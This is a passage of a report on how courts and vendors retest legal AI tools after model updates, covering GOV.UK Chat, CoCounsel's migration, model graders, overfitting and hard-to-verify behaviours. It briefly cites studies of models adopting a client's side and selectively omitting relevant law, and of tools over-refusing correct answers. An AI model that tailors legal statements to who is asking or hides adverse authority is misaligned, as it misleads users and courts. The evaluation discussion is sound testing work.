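The People's Law School, a nonprofit in British Columbia, runs a similar chatbot called Beagle+. It was 70% accurate in early trials with GPT-3.5, and moving to a GPT-4 model raised that to 90%, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory. Better retrieval, filtering and legal review then brought it to 99%. The model change could still have introduced some new failures that the large overall improvement hid.

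One of Beagle+'s early mistakes was to repeat the common misconception that private car sales are always final. This would make a good test item because a new model may well have learned the same misconception in training.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, is much larger. It uses guidance on the GOV.UK website to answer questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. The government opened it to users of its app in May 2026, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team's accuracy scores rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. The team credits its data scientists and better underlying models, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

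| | AVA | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alaska probate | All guidance on GOV.UK |
| Size of test | 89 questions, later 16 | 1,338 answers reviewed in the app trial |
| Who grades | Team members, by hand | Subject experts and automated tools |
| Published accuracy | None | 90% |
| Published questions | Both lists | None in the team's reports on its testing |

If the 90% came from those 1,338 answers, its margin of error would be less than two percentage points. A chatbot that got 14 of 16 questions right would score 88%, but its true accuracy could be from about 62% to 98%.

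A score of 90% would not satisfy Marz, though Marz's standard and the British one may be closer than they look. The British assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content, and many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. GOV.UK Chat also declines to answer some questions. It answers 88% of the questions within its scope, so a court comparing versions should track the share of questions answered along with accuracy, as it should for a legal research tool.

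The British team tests every change against datasets with known correct answers, using a mix of standard measures and a model as grader. Experts also read conversation logs, and software monitors live answers and flags problems for people to review. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria:

- sticking to the retrieved content
- answering relevant questions and handling out-of-scope ones correctly
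- factual accuracy
- completeness
- reliability
- avoiding inappropriate content

Each change had to aim at improving at least one of these without making any of the others worse. This is close to a release rule, and Alaska could adopt it at little cost. However, it is based on average scores, and the team's reports do not give the number of new failures after each change.

Updates can affect more than accuracy. In 2026 the British team found that the latest models were more powerful but slower, with answers taking 10.7 seconds on average. The team accepted the delay because it puts accuracy first, but its users were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers. A court should therefore also record response times for both versions.

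### What official rules require after an update

No federal rule required Alaska to rerun its questions. The White House Office of Management and Budget set rules in 2025 for AI in federal agencies, but these do not bind courts or state governments, so they do not cover Nevada's unemployment appeals tool either.

The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. AI used to decide claims for federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact. A federal chatbot that only explains procedures, as AVA does, might not count as high-impact.

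For high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects expected real-world results
- write an impact assessment, update it periodically and include procedures for reassessing the system after a significant modification
- monitor the system in use, with testing and periodic human review where feasible, in a way designed to detect changes to it

An agency that cannot see inside a vendor's product may test it by asking questions and observing the answers, or by sending the vendor test data and getting the results back. The rules exempt some small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. Otherwise, an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

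Agencies must reassess an AI after a significant modification, meaning one that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. But an agency often can't know whether a new model meets that definition until it has tested the model. The sensible reading is that agencies should run the suite after every model change and use the results to decide whether a full reassessment is due. The rules do not require agencies to put the same questions to the old and new versions, and they set no minimum number of questions.

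The federal courts have only interim guidance, which their AI task force sent to judges and staff in July 2025. The judiciary has not published it, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The guidance recommends that users review and independently verify all AI output, reminds them that they are accountable for the work, and encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

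The letter does not mention retesting a tool after an update. The guidance itself might, since the letter refers to suggestions on procurement without giving details. If users check every output, they protect the court even when a tool gets worse without warning, but each user would have to discover the regression separately. In September 2026 Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the task force, said more guidance could follow within a year.

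## Thomson Reuters moves a CoCounsel feature to a new model

In September 2025 Thomson Reuters described how it had moved Review Documents, a feature of its legal AI assistant CoCounsel, to a new language model. The feature answers questions about files that a user uploads. *From Testcase to Trust* (Alexander and Nodler, 2025) explains how the company's test cases exposed a serious fault before the new version reached customers. Those customers include most of the top US courts, according to company figures in Constellation Research's *Thomson Reuters brings agentic AI to legal workflows*.

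### How the migration went

1. The company set up the new model in a test environment, away from customers.
2. A lawyer named Jessica ran a set of test cases on it. Such a set can contain several hundred cases or more, and she had written an ideal answer for each.
3. Scorecard, a testing platform from engineers who had worked on Waymo's driverless cars, compared each answer with the ideal one and scored it. Jessica could then compare the scores for both models.
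4. One case kept scoring 1 out of 5 on every measure. Some others also did poorly, though not as badly.
5. Engineers rewrote the prompts over several rounds, and Jessica tested part of the set after each change.
6. The worst case rose to 4 out of 5 and began to pass 99% to 100% of the time. Others with the same fault began to pass every time.
7. The company judged the feature ready for release. Jessica still runs tests several times a day.

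In the worst test case, the model had to list the medications a patient was currently taking, with names and dosages. The right answer was two strengths of aspirin. The new model missed both and listed drugs the patient had stopped taking. A court could run into the same problem with the medical file in a disability benefits appeal.

Alexander and Nodler attribute the failure to a lack of detail, which seems only half right. Missing the aspirin makes the list incomplete, but listing old drugs is a different error, and a prompt that asks for fuller lists could make it worse. The model may have ignored the word "currently". If so, it might also list bail conditions that a judge has lifted, or liens that a homeowner has paid off. A few test items like these would show whether the repair fixed the real fault.

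The new model also answered the medication question correctly now and then, so a single run could have missed the problem.

### Repairing a known case

Overfitting means tuning a tool so closely to known test items that its score on them rises more than its performance on new ones. An engineer could make the medication case pass by adding the instruction "leave out any drug with a stop date", but the tool would be no better at recognising an expired bail condition.

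The other failing cases also recovered, which is some evidence that the real repair was broader than that. But those cases belonged to the same test set, so the team could see them while making the repair.

Overfitting can happen even if nobody writes a narrow instruction. Suppose engineers try ten prompts on 100 test items, and each prompt would pass 90% of all possible questions. If each prompt fails a different random selection of items, the best of the ten will score about 94% on average. The team would pick that prompt and report a four-point improvement that is due to chance.

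A reserve set, run only when the repairs are finished, guards against this. The figures below are invented.

| | Passes before the repair | Passes after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 240 items the engineers worked with | 216 (90%) | 238 (99%) |
| 60 reserve items | 54 (90%) | 55 (92%) |

The prompts have mostly learned the 240 items. On new questions, the tool is probably about as good as it was before.

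If the engineers see the score of 55 out of 60 on the reserve set and keep revising the prompts until it rises, the reserve items have become working items. The testers then need new reserve items.

Alexander and Nodler twice mention "dataset rotation" as part of the company's method but don't explain it. The term usually means swapping test items in and out so that nobody can tune the tool to a fixed list. They also say the team keeps updating the part of the set it uses between prompt changes. Both practices should reduce overfitting, but they make scores harder to compare over time. If the pass rate falls from 92% in spring to 89% in autumn, the autumn items may just have been harder. Testers can avoid this problem by running both versions of the tool on every new item, as long as the old version is still available.

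### What the account leaves out

The account shows that the company looks for regressions and repairs them. It does not show how good the released version was, because it omits:

- the overall scores of the old and new models
- the number of cases that the old model passed and the new one failed, before the repairs and at release
- the score that a new version must reach
- the number of runs behind the figure of 99% to 100%
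- whether anyone reran the whole set with the final prompts

The last omission matters most for a regression suite, because a prompt change that fixes one group of answers can break another, and testing only part of the set after each change could miss the new errors.

The addendum to Thomson Reuters' *Legal AI Benchmarking* (2024) reports a pass rate of 96.6% for Review Documents and pass rates between 90.6% and 98.8% for three other features. Each test set had 89 to 98 cases, so Review Documents failed about three. With so few cases, its true pass rate could be from about 90% to 99%.

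### How a model grades an answer

A model grader is a language model that receives the question, the gold answer, the tool's answer and grading instructions. It returns a score, usually with an explanation.

The main post of Thomson Reuters' *Legal AI Benchmarking* (2024) explains how the company prepares a model to grade CoCounsel's answers. A lawyer does the task by hand to produce an ideal answer, which colleagues review, and then compares CoCounsel's answer with the ideal one point by point. The team uses these comparisons to write grading instructions for each feature, so that the model can follow the lawyers' method. In 2024 the company was running more than 1,500 of these tests a night.

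In one test, CoCounsel had to determine whether a customer acquired in a merger could transfer a contract without the provider's consent. The ideal short answer was "Yes, with 30 days' prior written notice." CoCounsel's short answer was "Yes, with notice", but its longer explanation included the 30 days. The grader called the difference minor. A court might disagree, since a clerk may read only the short answer. The grading rule should therefore specify whether the short answer must be complete on its own.

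The team reviews failed tests by hand and spot-checks the passes. It may drop a test if the lawyers cannot agree on the answer.

A model grader will probably miss anything that neither the gold answer nor the instructions mention. *The brains behind the bot* (Ashraf, 2025) describes the development of a CoCounsel feature that drafts discovery requests, in which one side of a lawsuit asks the other for evidence. Specialist editors noticed that the drafts lacked several key definitions and left out some of the parties. Ashraf says nobody would have flagged these problems without the lawyers' review, although the team was also running automated tests.

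### Calibrating the grader against lawyers

To calibrate a grader, lawyers grade a sample of answers without seeing the model's grades, and the court compares the two sets of grades. The sample needs plenty of wrong answers. Suppose the lawyers fail 5 answers out of 100 and the grader also fails 5, but only two answers are failed by both. The grader has missed three of the five bad answers, even though the grades match on 94 of the 100. A court should therefore report the share of wrong answers that the grader caught, as it would for a citation checker.

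Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*. Their grader splits an answer about a contract into points, labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant, then adds any that are missing. On a public set of 170 answers, its correctness scores correlated at 0.70 with the lawyers' scores, where 1 is a perfect match. On data from Robin AI, the company behind much of the study, the correlation was only 0.26, even though the rounded scores matched 95% of the time. Most answers were fully correct, so a grader could match most scores without being good at finding errors. The researchers had added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers to the public set for this reason.

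Splitting the answers also helped the lawyers. Their agreement with each other on correctness rose from 77% to 88%.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) has some of the best results for model graders. Three lawyers and three models graded 341 points in 45 answers. The lawyers agreed with their own majority on 83.4% of the points, for a kappa of 0.64. Each model matched that majority at least as well as a typical lawyer did, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.73. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 as their grader partly because its errors were balanced, with 5.6% false passes and 7.0% false failures.

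*LEXam* (2025) supports the same conclusion for law exams. Three legal experts and a group of model graders scored 50 answers. For each expert, the models' score was closer than that expert's to the average of the other two experts on 34 to 37 answers.

A grader that wrongly fails answers much more often than it wrongly passes them can still suit a regression suite. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers about statutes against official ones and agreed with human raters (two of the researchers, not lawyers) 88.3% of the time. It wrongly passed 0.9% of the answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, often because a correct answer was less specific than the official one. At those rates, about 28% of its failures would be false alarms, but only about 1.4% of its passes would be wrong. That works well for a court whose lawyers read every new failure but only a sample of the passes.

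Graders do worse on the overall quality of legal drafting. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then asked 51 lawyers to judge them. When the lawyers scored each answer against a list of criteria, their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the intended order. When they compared two answers side by side, the correlation was 0.91, and a judgment took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the lawyers' at only 0.20 for scoring and 0.38 for comparisons. These correlations are coarse because each ranking has only three levels, so single figures should not carry much weight.

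Side-by-side comparison suits a court because after an update it already has two answers to each question. But the better answers in this study tended to be longer, and length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them. A court could use comparisons to judge drafting quality and a gold answer to catch errors of law, which a longer, more polished answer might hide.

Magesh and colleagues at Stanford took a stricter view in 2024. They wrote that their questions "must be qualitatively evaluated by hand", because adherence to authority matters so much in legal work, and rejected methods that let AI tools check themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which compared a model's grades with those of a real Polish examining committee, is also sceptical of using models as graders.

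The newer results weaken the Stanford argument where lawyers have already written a good gold answer, because the grader then has much less law to work out. The argument still holds for checking whether a cited page supports a claim, given how many wrong pages the models accepted in Verma's tests. It seems reasonable to let a model grade the points in the gold answer, and to have lawyers check the citations that matter, every item whose grade changed, and a sample of the rest.

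### When the grader itself changes

When a court uses a model to grade a legal AI tool, either the tool's model or the grader's can change. Suppose a tool gives 180 correct answers out of 200 both before and after an update. The court grades the old answers with a grader that wrongly fails 2% of correct answers, or about 4. Before the court grades the new answers, the grader's supplier replaces its model with one that wrongly fails 15% of correct answers, the rate in *Beyond Case Law*. The grader now wrongly fails 27 answers, so the tool appears to have about 23 more failures although it is no worse.

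A newer or larger grader does not always agree more closely with lawyers. On side-by-side comparisons in Yang and colleagues' study, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini had a correlation of 0.61 with the lawyers, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.4. But weaker models can also be a poor choice. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), strong models agreed well with Korean lawyers, while weaker open models agreed only to a limited extent.

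Graders can rank tools in the same order even if one is stricter than another. The four graders in *Magis-Bench* (2026) ranked systems almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1, so changing the grader might not affect which of two tools comes out ahead. It could still change which individual tests pass or fail, and a regression suite depends on those results.

Graders may also favour writing that resembles their own. Enguehard and colleagues tried to avoid this by using different models to write and grade the answers, although both were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a vendor moves its tool to a model from the same family as the grader, the grades could rise even if the answers are no better. A grader from a company that built neither the old model nor the new one would be safer.

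The best protection is to save every answer. When the grader changes, the court can have the new grader regrade the saved answers from both versions, along with a fixed sample that lawyers have already graded.

### CoCoBench

CoCounsel has changed a great deal since the 2025 account. In April 2026, Thomson Reuters announced a version of CoCounsel Legal "[b]uilt from the ground up", according to Ramanathan (2026) in *CoCounsel Legal*. It can plan and carry out a whole assignment, such as researching and drafting a motion to dismiss.

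The company built a new test, CoCoBench, for this kind of work. Lawyers wrote its hundreds of tasks, which include a fixed core for tracking performance over time (Alexander, 2026, *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*). In one task, the tool receives an antitrust complaint against a client and has to pick out the important facts, research the law on each claim and defence, and write the client a memo.

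CoCoBench grades both the finished work and the record of what the tool cited along the way. That record can reveal an error that is not visible in the final document, such as a rule taken from an overruled case that the document does not cite. The Stanford researchers noticed this problem in Westlaw's answers.

The benchmark separates properly supported claims from those with no citation, faulty reasoning, an invented authority or the wrong source. It also grades misattributions by severity. Citing a passage that partly supports a reasonable inference, for example, is less serious than citing one that does not support the claim at all. These grades would help a court notice an answer getting worse before it fails outright.

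*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports CoCounsel Legal's results on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. CoCounsel Legal finished each task in under eight minutes, and experienced lawyers preferred its answer to the expert-written reference on nearly 40% of them.

This is impressive, but it makes grading harder. If the tool makes a good argument that the reference lacks, a grader that compares the two may give no credit for it. An update could then lose that argument without lowering the score. When lawyers find a better answer, they should add its best points to the reference and regrade both versions.

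Alexander says that the automated part of CoCoBench identifies regressions, but he gives no figures for them. He also does not say in how many of the other 60% of tasks the tool equalled the reference and in how many it did worse.

### A smaller vendor's release check

Vaquill, a small legal AI company, publishes more detail about what can stop a release. Its *How We Keep a Legal-AI Product From Regressing* describes a two-part test suite.

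The first part tests routing, the step that decides which product function handles a request. If a user writes "do not summarize this lease, quote its notice provision", the product should not produce a summary. More than 1,300 such prompts run in seconds because routing normally matches patterns in the text without using a language model. When the company confirms that a model has routed a request wrongly, it adds a fixed rule to prevent the mistake and keeps a test for it.

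The second part runs 61 scenarios on the live product, including 15 questions about US law. A program checks for required phrases and for sources from the wrong country. A model then grades each answer against the documents that the tool retrieved, so it does not reject a correct statement about a statute newer than its training. But if the search missed the controlling case, a grader that sees only the retrieved documents may miss it too.

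Before a release, Vaquill compares the results with the last saved run. A new failure or a large drop in a category's scores blocks the release until the company understands it. This rule is stricter and clearer than anything in the CoCounsel account. But a series of small declines could pass unnoticed if Vaquill compares each run only with the one before. Keeping one older run as a fixed baseline would catch them.

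Fifteen legal questions are also very few, about as many as on Alaska's short list. Vaquill's post describes a sensible method, but Vaquill publishes no scores to show how well it works.

### What a court can ask its vendor for

A vendor can test far more than a court can, because it has lawyers who write test cases full time and it can see the prompts and the search results. But it also chooses the cases, the grader and the passing score, and it has a commercial reason to release the update. Its cases reflect all its customers, so they may not cover a particular court's local rules.

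Thomson Reuters tells buyers in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* that without independent benchmarking they may have to guess whether a tool meets their needs. CoCounsel came second overall in an outside test in February 2025, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking*. Thomson Reuters did not opt into the Vals test of legal research that October.

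In August 2026 Thomson Reuters planned to make its own model, called Thomson, the default for a CoCounsel feature that reviews documents in bulk, and to extend it to other legal products over the following year. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) reports that when the company gave four models the same access to its legal content, they scored between 0.81 and 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89. A court can conclude from these scores that Thomson is competitive on average, but cannot tell which answers will change when the feature switches models.

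A contract could require the vendor to provide more:

| What to ask for | What the court can do with it |
|---|---|
| Notice before any change to the model, prompts, search or citator | Recheck its gold answers and run its suite in time |
| Access to both versions for a few weeks, with automated runs | Put the same questions to both on the same day |
| Results for each test item on both versions | Count and read the new failures |
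| The grader's version, instructions and record against lawyers | Judge whether a change in scores came from the grader |
| Results on items the engineers had not seen | Check for overfitting |

A vendor may reasonably refuse to hand over its test items, because publishing them would spoil them as tests. It could instead give the subject and both grades for each item, and let a lawyer from the court read the new failures in confidence.

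Every question the court puts to a hosted tool passes through the vendor's servers, so the vendor could find the reserve items in its logs after the first run. The contract should forbid the vendor from using the court's test questions to train models or adjust prompts. The court should still replace some of the reserve items after each run, since it would have trouble proving a breach.

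## Which legal behaviours are hardest to re-verify after an update

The hardest behaviours to re-verify are those whose failures don't show in the answer. A clerk can catch an invented case by looking it up, but if the answer leaves out the controlling case, every case the clerk checks may be real and accurately described.

### What each case could check cheaply

The seven cases divided the work between software and experts in different ways.

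| Case | Cheap to check | Needed a lawyer or other expert |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford test of research tools | Almost nothing | Every answer and its citations |
| *Rahimi* | Whether a citator showed a pending review or a reversal | What the Supreme Court's decision left open |
| Unemployment law in fifty states | 1,647 yes-or-no answers per tool | STARA's 181 apparent false positives |
| LePhantomCite | Whether a case exists and a quotation matches | Whether the case supports the statement |
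| Eight ChatGPT versions | Whether more than 8,000 citations match real cases | Whether those cases support the text, which the study did not measure |
| Alaska's chatbot | Asking the questions | Judging every answer |
| CoCounsel migration | Scoring answers against ideal ones | Writing the ideal answers and reviewing failures |

Experts can write ideal answers before a test run or grade the tool's answers after it. Alaska's team and the Stanford graders did the latter, so each new version takes as much work to grade as the last. At Thomson Reuters, lawyers write the ideal answers first, and a model then does most of the grading. This suits a regression suite better because a court can reuse the ideal answers after every update, as long as someone keeps them current.

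Evaluations differ on whether an omission counts as an error. In the Stanford study, Magesh and colleagues counted a true but incomplete answer as correct. In the unemployment study, a tool lost points for missing a state's rule, and CoCounsel's worst result was partly due to its failure to list two strengths of aspirin. An update that made a tool omit exceptions might even raise its score under the Stanford rules, because shorter answers contain fewer statements that could be false.

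They also disagree about who should grade. The Stanford team refused to use models, while Thomson Reuters depends on them.

### Four questions that predict the difficulty

1. Is there a fixed right answer?
2. Can a program decide whether the tool gave it?
3. How rare is the failure?
4. How often does the answer change when the tool has not?

The first two determine how much expert time each answer takes, and the other two determine how many answers a court needs. If an update doubles a failure rate from 20% to 40%, the court needs about 80 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 from each version.

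The table ranks eleven behaviours from easiest to hardest. The seven cases barely measure the last five.

| Behaviour | One right answer? | Can a program decide? | How common are failures? | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing cases that exist | Yes | Yes, apart from gaps in the database | Rare | Little |
| Quoting accurately | Yes | Yes, with the opinion's text | Probably rare | Little |
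| Giving the right page | Usually | Only with official page numbers | Unknown | Little |
| Answering yes or no about a statute | Yes, if the question is precise | Yes, once lawyers have checked the gold answer | Common | Some |
| Stating a case's holding | Yes, in many wordings | Partly | Fairly common | Some |
| Citing sources that support the statement | Usually | No | Common | Some |
| Declining questions outside the tool's scope | Usually | Partly | Common in the closest test | Some |
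| Stating the same law to both sides | Yes for the law, no for the advice | Partly | Unknown | A lot on hard questions |
| Recognising whether the law is settled | Usually | No | Common | A lot on hard questions |
| Including the controlling authority | Often | Only against a prepared list | Common | A lot |
| Completing a multi-step task | Rarely | No | Very common | Probably a lot |

These are rough judgements, and the last column is the least certain because most studies run each question only once. Citations come first, even though fabrications are rare, because each answer contains several citations and a program can check thousands of them at almost no cost.

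### Declining questions outside the tool's scope

Alaska's chatbot covers only probate, and its team cut all ten questions on other subjects from the short test. Those questions would have been fairly easy to grade, because a reader can usually tell whether the chatbot gave advice it should not have given, even though polite refusals vary in wording.

The closest evidence on declining to answer comes from a multiple-choice task in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). The task used 5,314 passages in which a court cites a case and describes its holding. Models saw each passage without the holding and had to pick the right one from a list. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

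The models tested were mostly small and cheap, and ran with little reasoning enabled. Rejecting a wrong holding is also a different task from declining a question about family law, so the figures only suggest a possible problem.

More cautious models made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct holdings. Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, wrongly picked a holding in only 30% of the items with no correct option. But it chose "none of these" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was listed, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

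An update that improves a tool's answers can also make it less likely to decline to answer when it should. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason reduced their ability to abstain by an average of 24%. It also cites a finding by Yang and others that prompts with missing information were twice as likely as complete ones to do worse after a change of model or prompt. People without lawyers often leave out important facts because they don't know which ones matter, so the test suite for a public chatbot should include incomplete questions.

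A regression test of whether a model notices missing facts should also include questions that give all the facts needed. *Thomson* (2026) describes a test of 144 legal questions with facts missing, in which the model has to recognise what it still needs to know. Because every question is incomplete, the test cannot detect a model that asks for more facts when it already has enough.

The nearest workable test is a set of paired questions, one outside the tool's scope and one inside it. For example, "My sister stole my truck", from Alaska's long list, is outside probate, so the chatbot should refer the person elsewhere. It should answer "My sister took my late mother's truck before anyone opened probate", which is a probate question. With 20 such pairs, a court can score the two kinds of question separately and see whether an update has made the chatbot answer more questions it should refer,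 or refer more questions it should answer. Someone should also check that each referral is to a real service.

*Thomson* also has 1,616 items that test refusal under pressure. In these, a user asks the model to draft a passage relying on an overruled case, and the model passes if it declines or explains why the case is unusable. A court whose tool drafts orders could write a few similar items using overruled cases from its own jurisdiction.

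### Stating the same law to both sides

When a landlord and a tenant ask a court's chatbot the same question, the practical advice can differ, but the chatbot should state the same law to both. For example, when a federal agency is a party to a civil case, every party has 60 days to appeal, so a tool should give the agency's lawyer the same deadline as a woman who sued the agency over her benefits.

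*DLawBench* (2026) tested models in legal consultations and found that they can adopt a client's view of a dispute and then use their legal knowledge to support it. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) examines a subtler risk, that a model acting for one side will selectively leave out relevant information, even though every sentence in its answer could be true.

There seems to be no published figure for how often a tool states the law differently to each side. In the Stanford test, going along with the user's mistake contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinations, but the questions did not involve two users on opposite sides.

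A court can test this by writing each question in three versions, one from each side and one neutral. The grader should check all three answers against a single gold answer that lists the rule, its main exceptions and the authority, and should ignore differences in advice. Comparing the answers only with each other would miss cases where the tool gives both sides the same wrong rule.

Testers should run the neutral version twice to show how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose that on 40 questions, the stated rule changes four times between the two neutral runs and five times between the two sides' versions. That suggests little or no bias. If the neutral runs still differ four times after an update but the two sides' versions differ 14 times, the tool has probably become more sensitive to who is asking.

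The questions should have settled answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that models can give different answers to identically worded questions about close appeals.

### Recognising whether the law is settled

A tool can present a settled question as open, or an open question as settled.

When asked about Eleventh Circuit employees punished for taking family or medical leave, Lexis+ AI cited *Lapham v. Walgreen* (2023) only as an example of what "some courts" had done, although that decision settles the question. The answer looks careful, so a grader who rewards caution might pass it.

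A tool could make either mistake with *Rahimi*. Before *Perez-Gallan*, it would not have been justified in giving a confident yes or no on whether the gun ban was generally valid for people under restraining orders with no finding of a threat. A tool that still calls this an open question is now wrong.

The best figures come from *Legal Research Bench*, which gave 13 models access to web and case-law search and tested them on 413 questions written by lawyers. An answer passed only if it met every criterion the lawyers considered essential and its sources passed a check. The models passed 17.9% of the time on the 27 questions about whether courts agree, compared with 27.2% overall. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the 17.9% figure runs from 8.5% to 28.2%).

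Firmer evidence comes from a larger group of 116 questions that involved combining several authorities or resolving conflicts between them. The pass rate on these was 20.4%, compared with 29.9% on the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of criteria and sources. But an answer fails if it misses any essential point, so some of these failures had nothing to do with whether the law was settled.

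Court decisions offer a ready supply of test questions, but these need to be chosen carefully. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a dissent in an appeal as a sign that a legal question is hard. However, the law can be settled despite a dissent, because an appeals court's two-to-one decision usually binds the trial courts below it.

Disagreements between appeals courts make better test items, because the gold answer can state which courts have taken which view even if nobody knows which side is right. The lawyers who write the items need a definition of "unsettled". Taranukhin and Shwartz offer a usable one: a point is unsettled when valid sources conflict or no controlling source resolves it. They would give a model credit for identifying the conflict and penalise it for presenting a contested argument as settled advice.

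A court could ask the tool the same question about two circuits, one that has decided the point and one that has not. A tool that always reports a disagreement, or never does, would fail half of these items. A lawyer should recheck the items about undecided circuits before every run, because a new appeals decision could settle the point.

### Leaving out controlling or adverse authority

Lexis+ AI's response to the Stanford researchers stated that a new Missouri law made unauthorised sleeping or camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour. It cited *Byrd v. State* without mentioning that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the law in that case. A citation lookup would miss this error because the case exists and discusses the law.

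In that example, a reader could find the missing fact by opening the cited case. The problem is worse when the tool leaves out the case altogether. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose lawyers catch 99% of fabricated citations, but whose research tool omits a controlling case from 20% of its drafts. Checking the remaining citations would not reveal the omission, so the firm could measure its fabrication problem accurately and still send out one defective memo in five.

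Those rates are invented, but real tools also leave out important points. In *Legal Research Bench*, answers failed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria 29.5% of the time. Some of those failures were wrong statements rather than omissions, so 29.5% is an upper bound on how often answers left out a central point.

Model graders may not help much unless they are told what to look for. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies a grader for AI-written medical notes whose standard instructions stated that leaving out information from the consultation was not an error. A court that uses a vendor's grader should check its instructions for a similar rule. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court decisions, gives an example in which a small model accepted a summary that had the right outcome but left out essential reasoning.

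The best way to catch omissions is for a lawyer to list, before anyone runs the tool, the authorities that any good answer must include and the point each one supports. For the Missouri question, the list would contain *Byrd* and the fact that it struck the law down. A program can check whether the citation appears, and a model or lawyer can check whether the answer states the outcome. The list should be short, and it should allow substitutes where two cases establish the same rule.

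Each *Legal Research Bench* question took about four hours of lawyers' work and had about six sources on average, so 50 similar items would take about 200 hours. A court could cut that time considerably by starting from its own past orders, where a judge has already identified the controlling cases. The parties' briefs are also useful, because each side has a strong incentive to find authority that hurts the other's case.

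If the lawyer also missed an authority, the test will not show that it is missing. The court could pool the cases that either version cites and have a lawyer review any that are not on the list. It should also run important items several times and count how often each required case appears, because identical runs can cite different authorities, as they did in the Italian tax study.

### Keeping a multi-step task sound

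In one of the public questions in *Legal Research Bench*, a Virginia trucking company leased two refrigerated trailers owned by a finance firm. Both trailers broke down, their manufacturer went bankrupt, and the company stopped paying the finance firm. The question is whether the company was entitled to stop.

To answer correctly, the tool must first recognise the contract as a "finance lease", in which the owner only supplies the money. It must then check that this is not a consumer lease, and find the rule that made the company's promise to pay irrevocable once it accepted the trailers. The company must therefore keep paying and pursue the bankrupt manufacturer's estate. If the tool starts by treating the contract as an ordinary lease, its advice can be wrong even when every later step follows logically.

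Small declines at each step compound in a chain like this. If a task has five steps and the tool gets each one right 95% of the time when the earlier ones are right, it completes the whole task correctly 77% of the time. If an update lowers the rate for each step to 93%, the rate for the whole task falls to 70%.

The models failed the trailer question in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but missed one essential point. Kimi K2.6 made all the essential points but cited nothing, after 174 calls to its search and reading tools. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76% of the available marks. A suite that recorded only "fail" would hide these differences. The number of steps doesn't indicate quality either, since Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns of any model across all the questions and had the highest pass rate.

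Answering even one question can take a lot of work. When Vals AI (2025) asked for a survey of all fifty states, Counsel Stack timed out and Alexi summarised a secondary source that covered only some states. ChatGPT and the human lawyers gave complete and correct answers but cited few authoritative sources.

*Parthenon Law* (2026) sorted the errors AI agents made on legal tasks and found that most were missing facts, wrong numbers or dates, misused legal rules, the wrong form of document, or gaps in coverage. The mix was similar across areas of law, so a court could use one checklist for most of its long tasks.

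*Legal Research Bench* grades only the final answer, because different routes can lead to the same result. That is sensible for ranking models, but after an update a court also needs to know which step failed. The court can test each step separately, supplying the correct results of the earlier steps. For example, if the new version fails to identify a finance lease but handles every later step correctly, the court can trace the error to that identification.

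A planted error would test whether the tool can recover from a mistake. The court gives the tool half-finished memos to complete. Half of them wrongly call the contract an ordinary lease, and the other half classify it correctly. A sound tool should fix the wrong classifications and leave the correct ones alone. Neither test covers everything that can go wrong when a tool plans its own work, so lawyers should still read each version's work on a few complete tasks.

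### Whether having several acceptable answers is the real problem

A behaviour can be hard to re-verify when it has several acceptable answers. If a tool finds for the employer one day and for the employee the next, and both analyses are sound, no gold answer can show that the tool got worse. *Legal Research Bench* includes only questions on which lawyers can agree.

Pincites are a problem for this theory. A quotation usually appears on just one page, yet GPT-5 missed nearly half of the wrong page numbers in the citation-checking experiment. This was partly because free databases often lack the publishers' official page numbers.

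When a pincite supports a paraphrase instead of a quotation, someone has to judge whether the cited page supports the paraphrase. Verma's tests showed that models do this poorly even when given the page, so missing data explains only some of the difficulty. A pincite can be hard to check even though it has one right answer.

Refusals, by contrast, are quick to grade, even though there are hundreds of good ways to tell someone that a probate chatbot can't help with a stolen truck.

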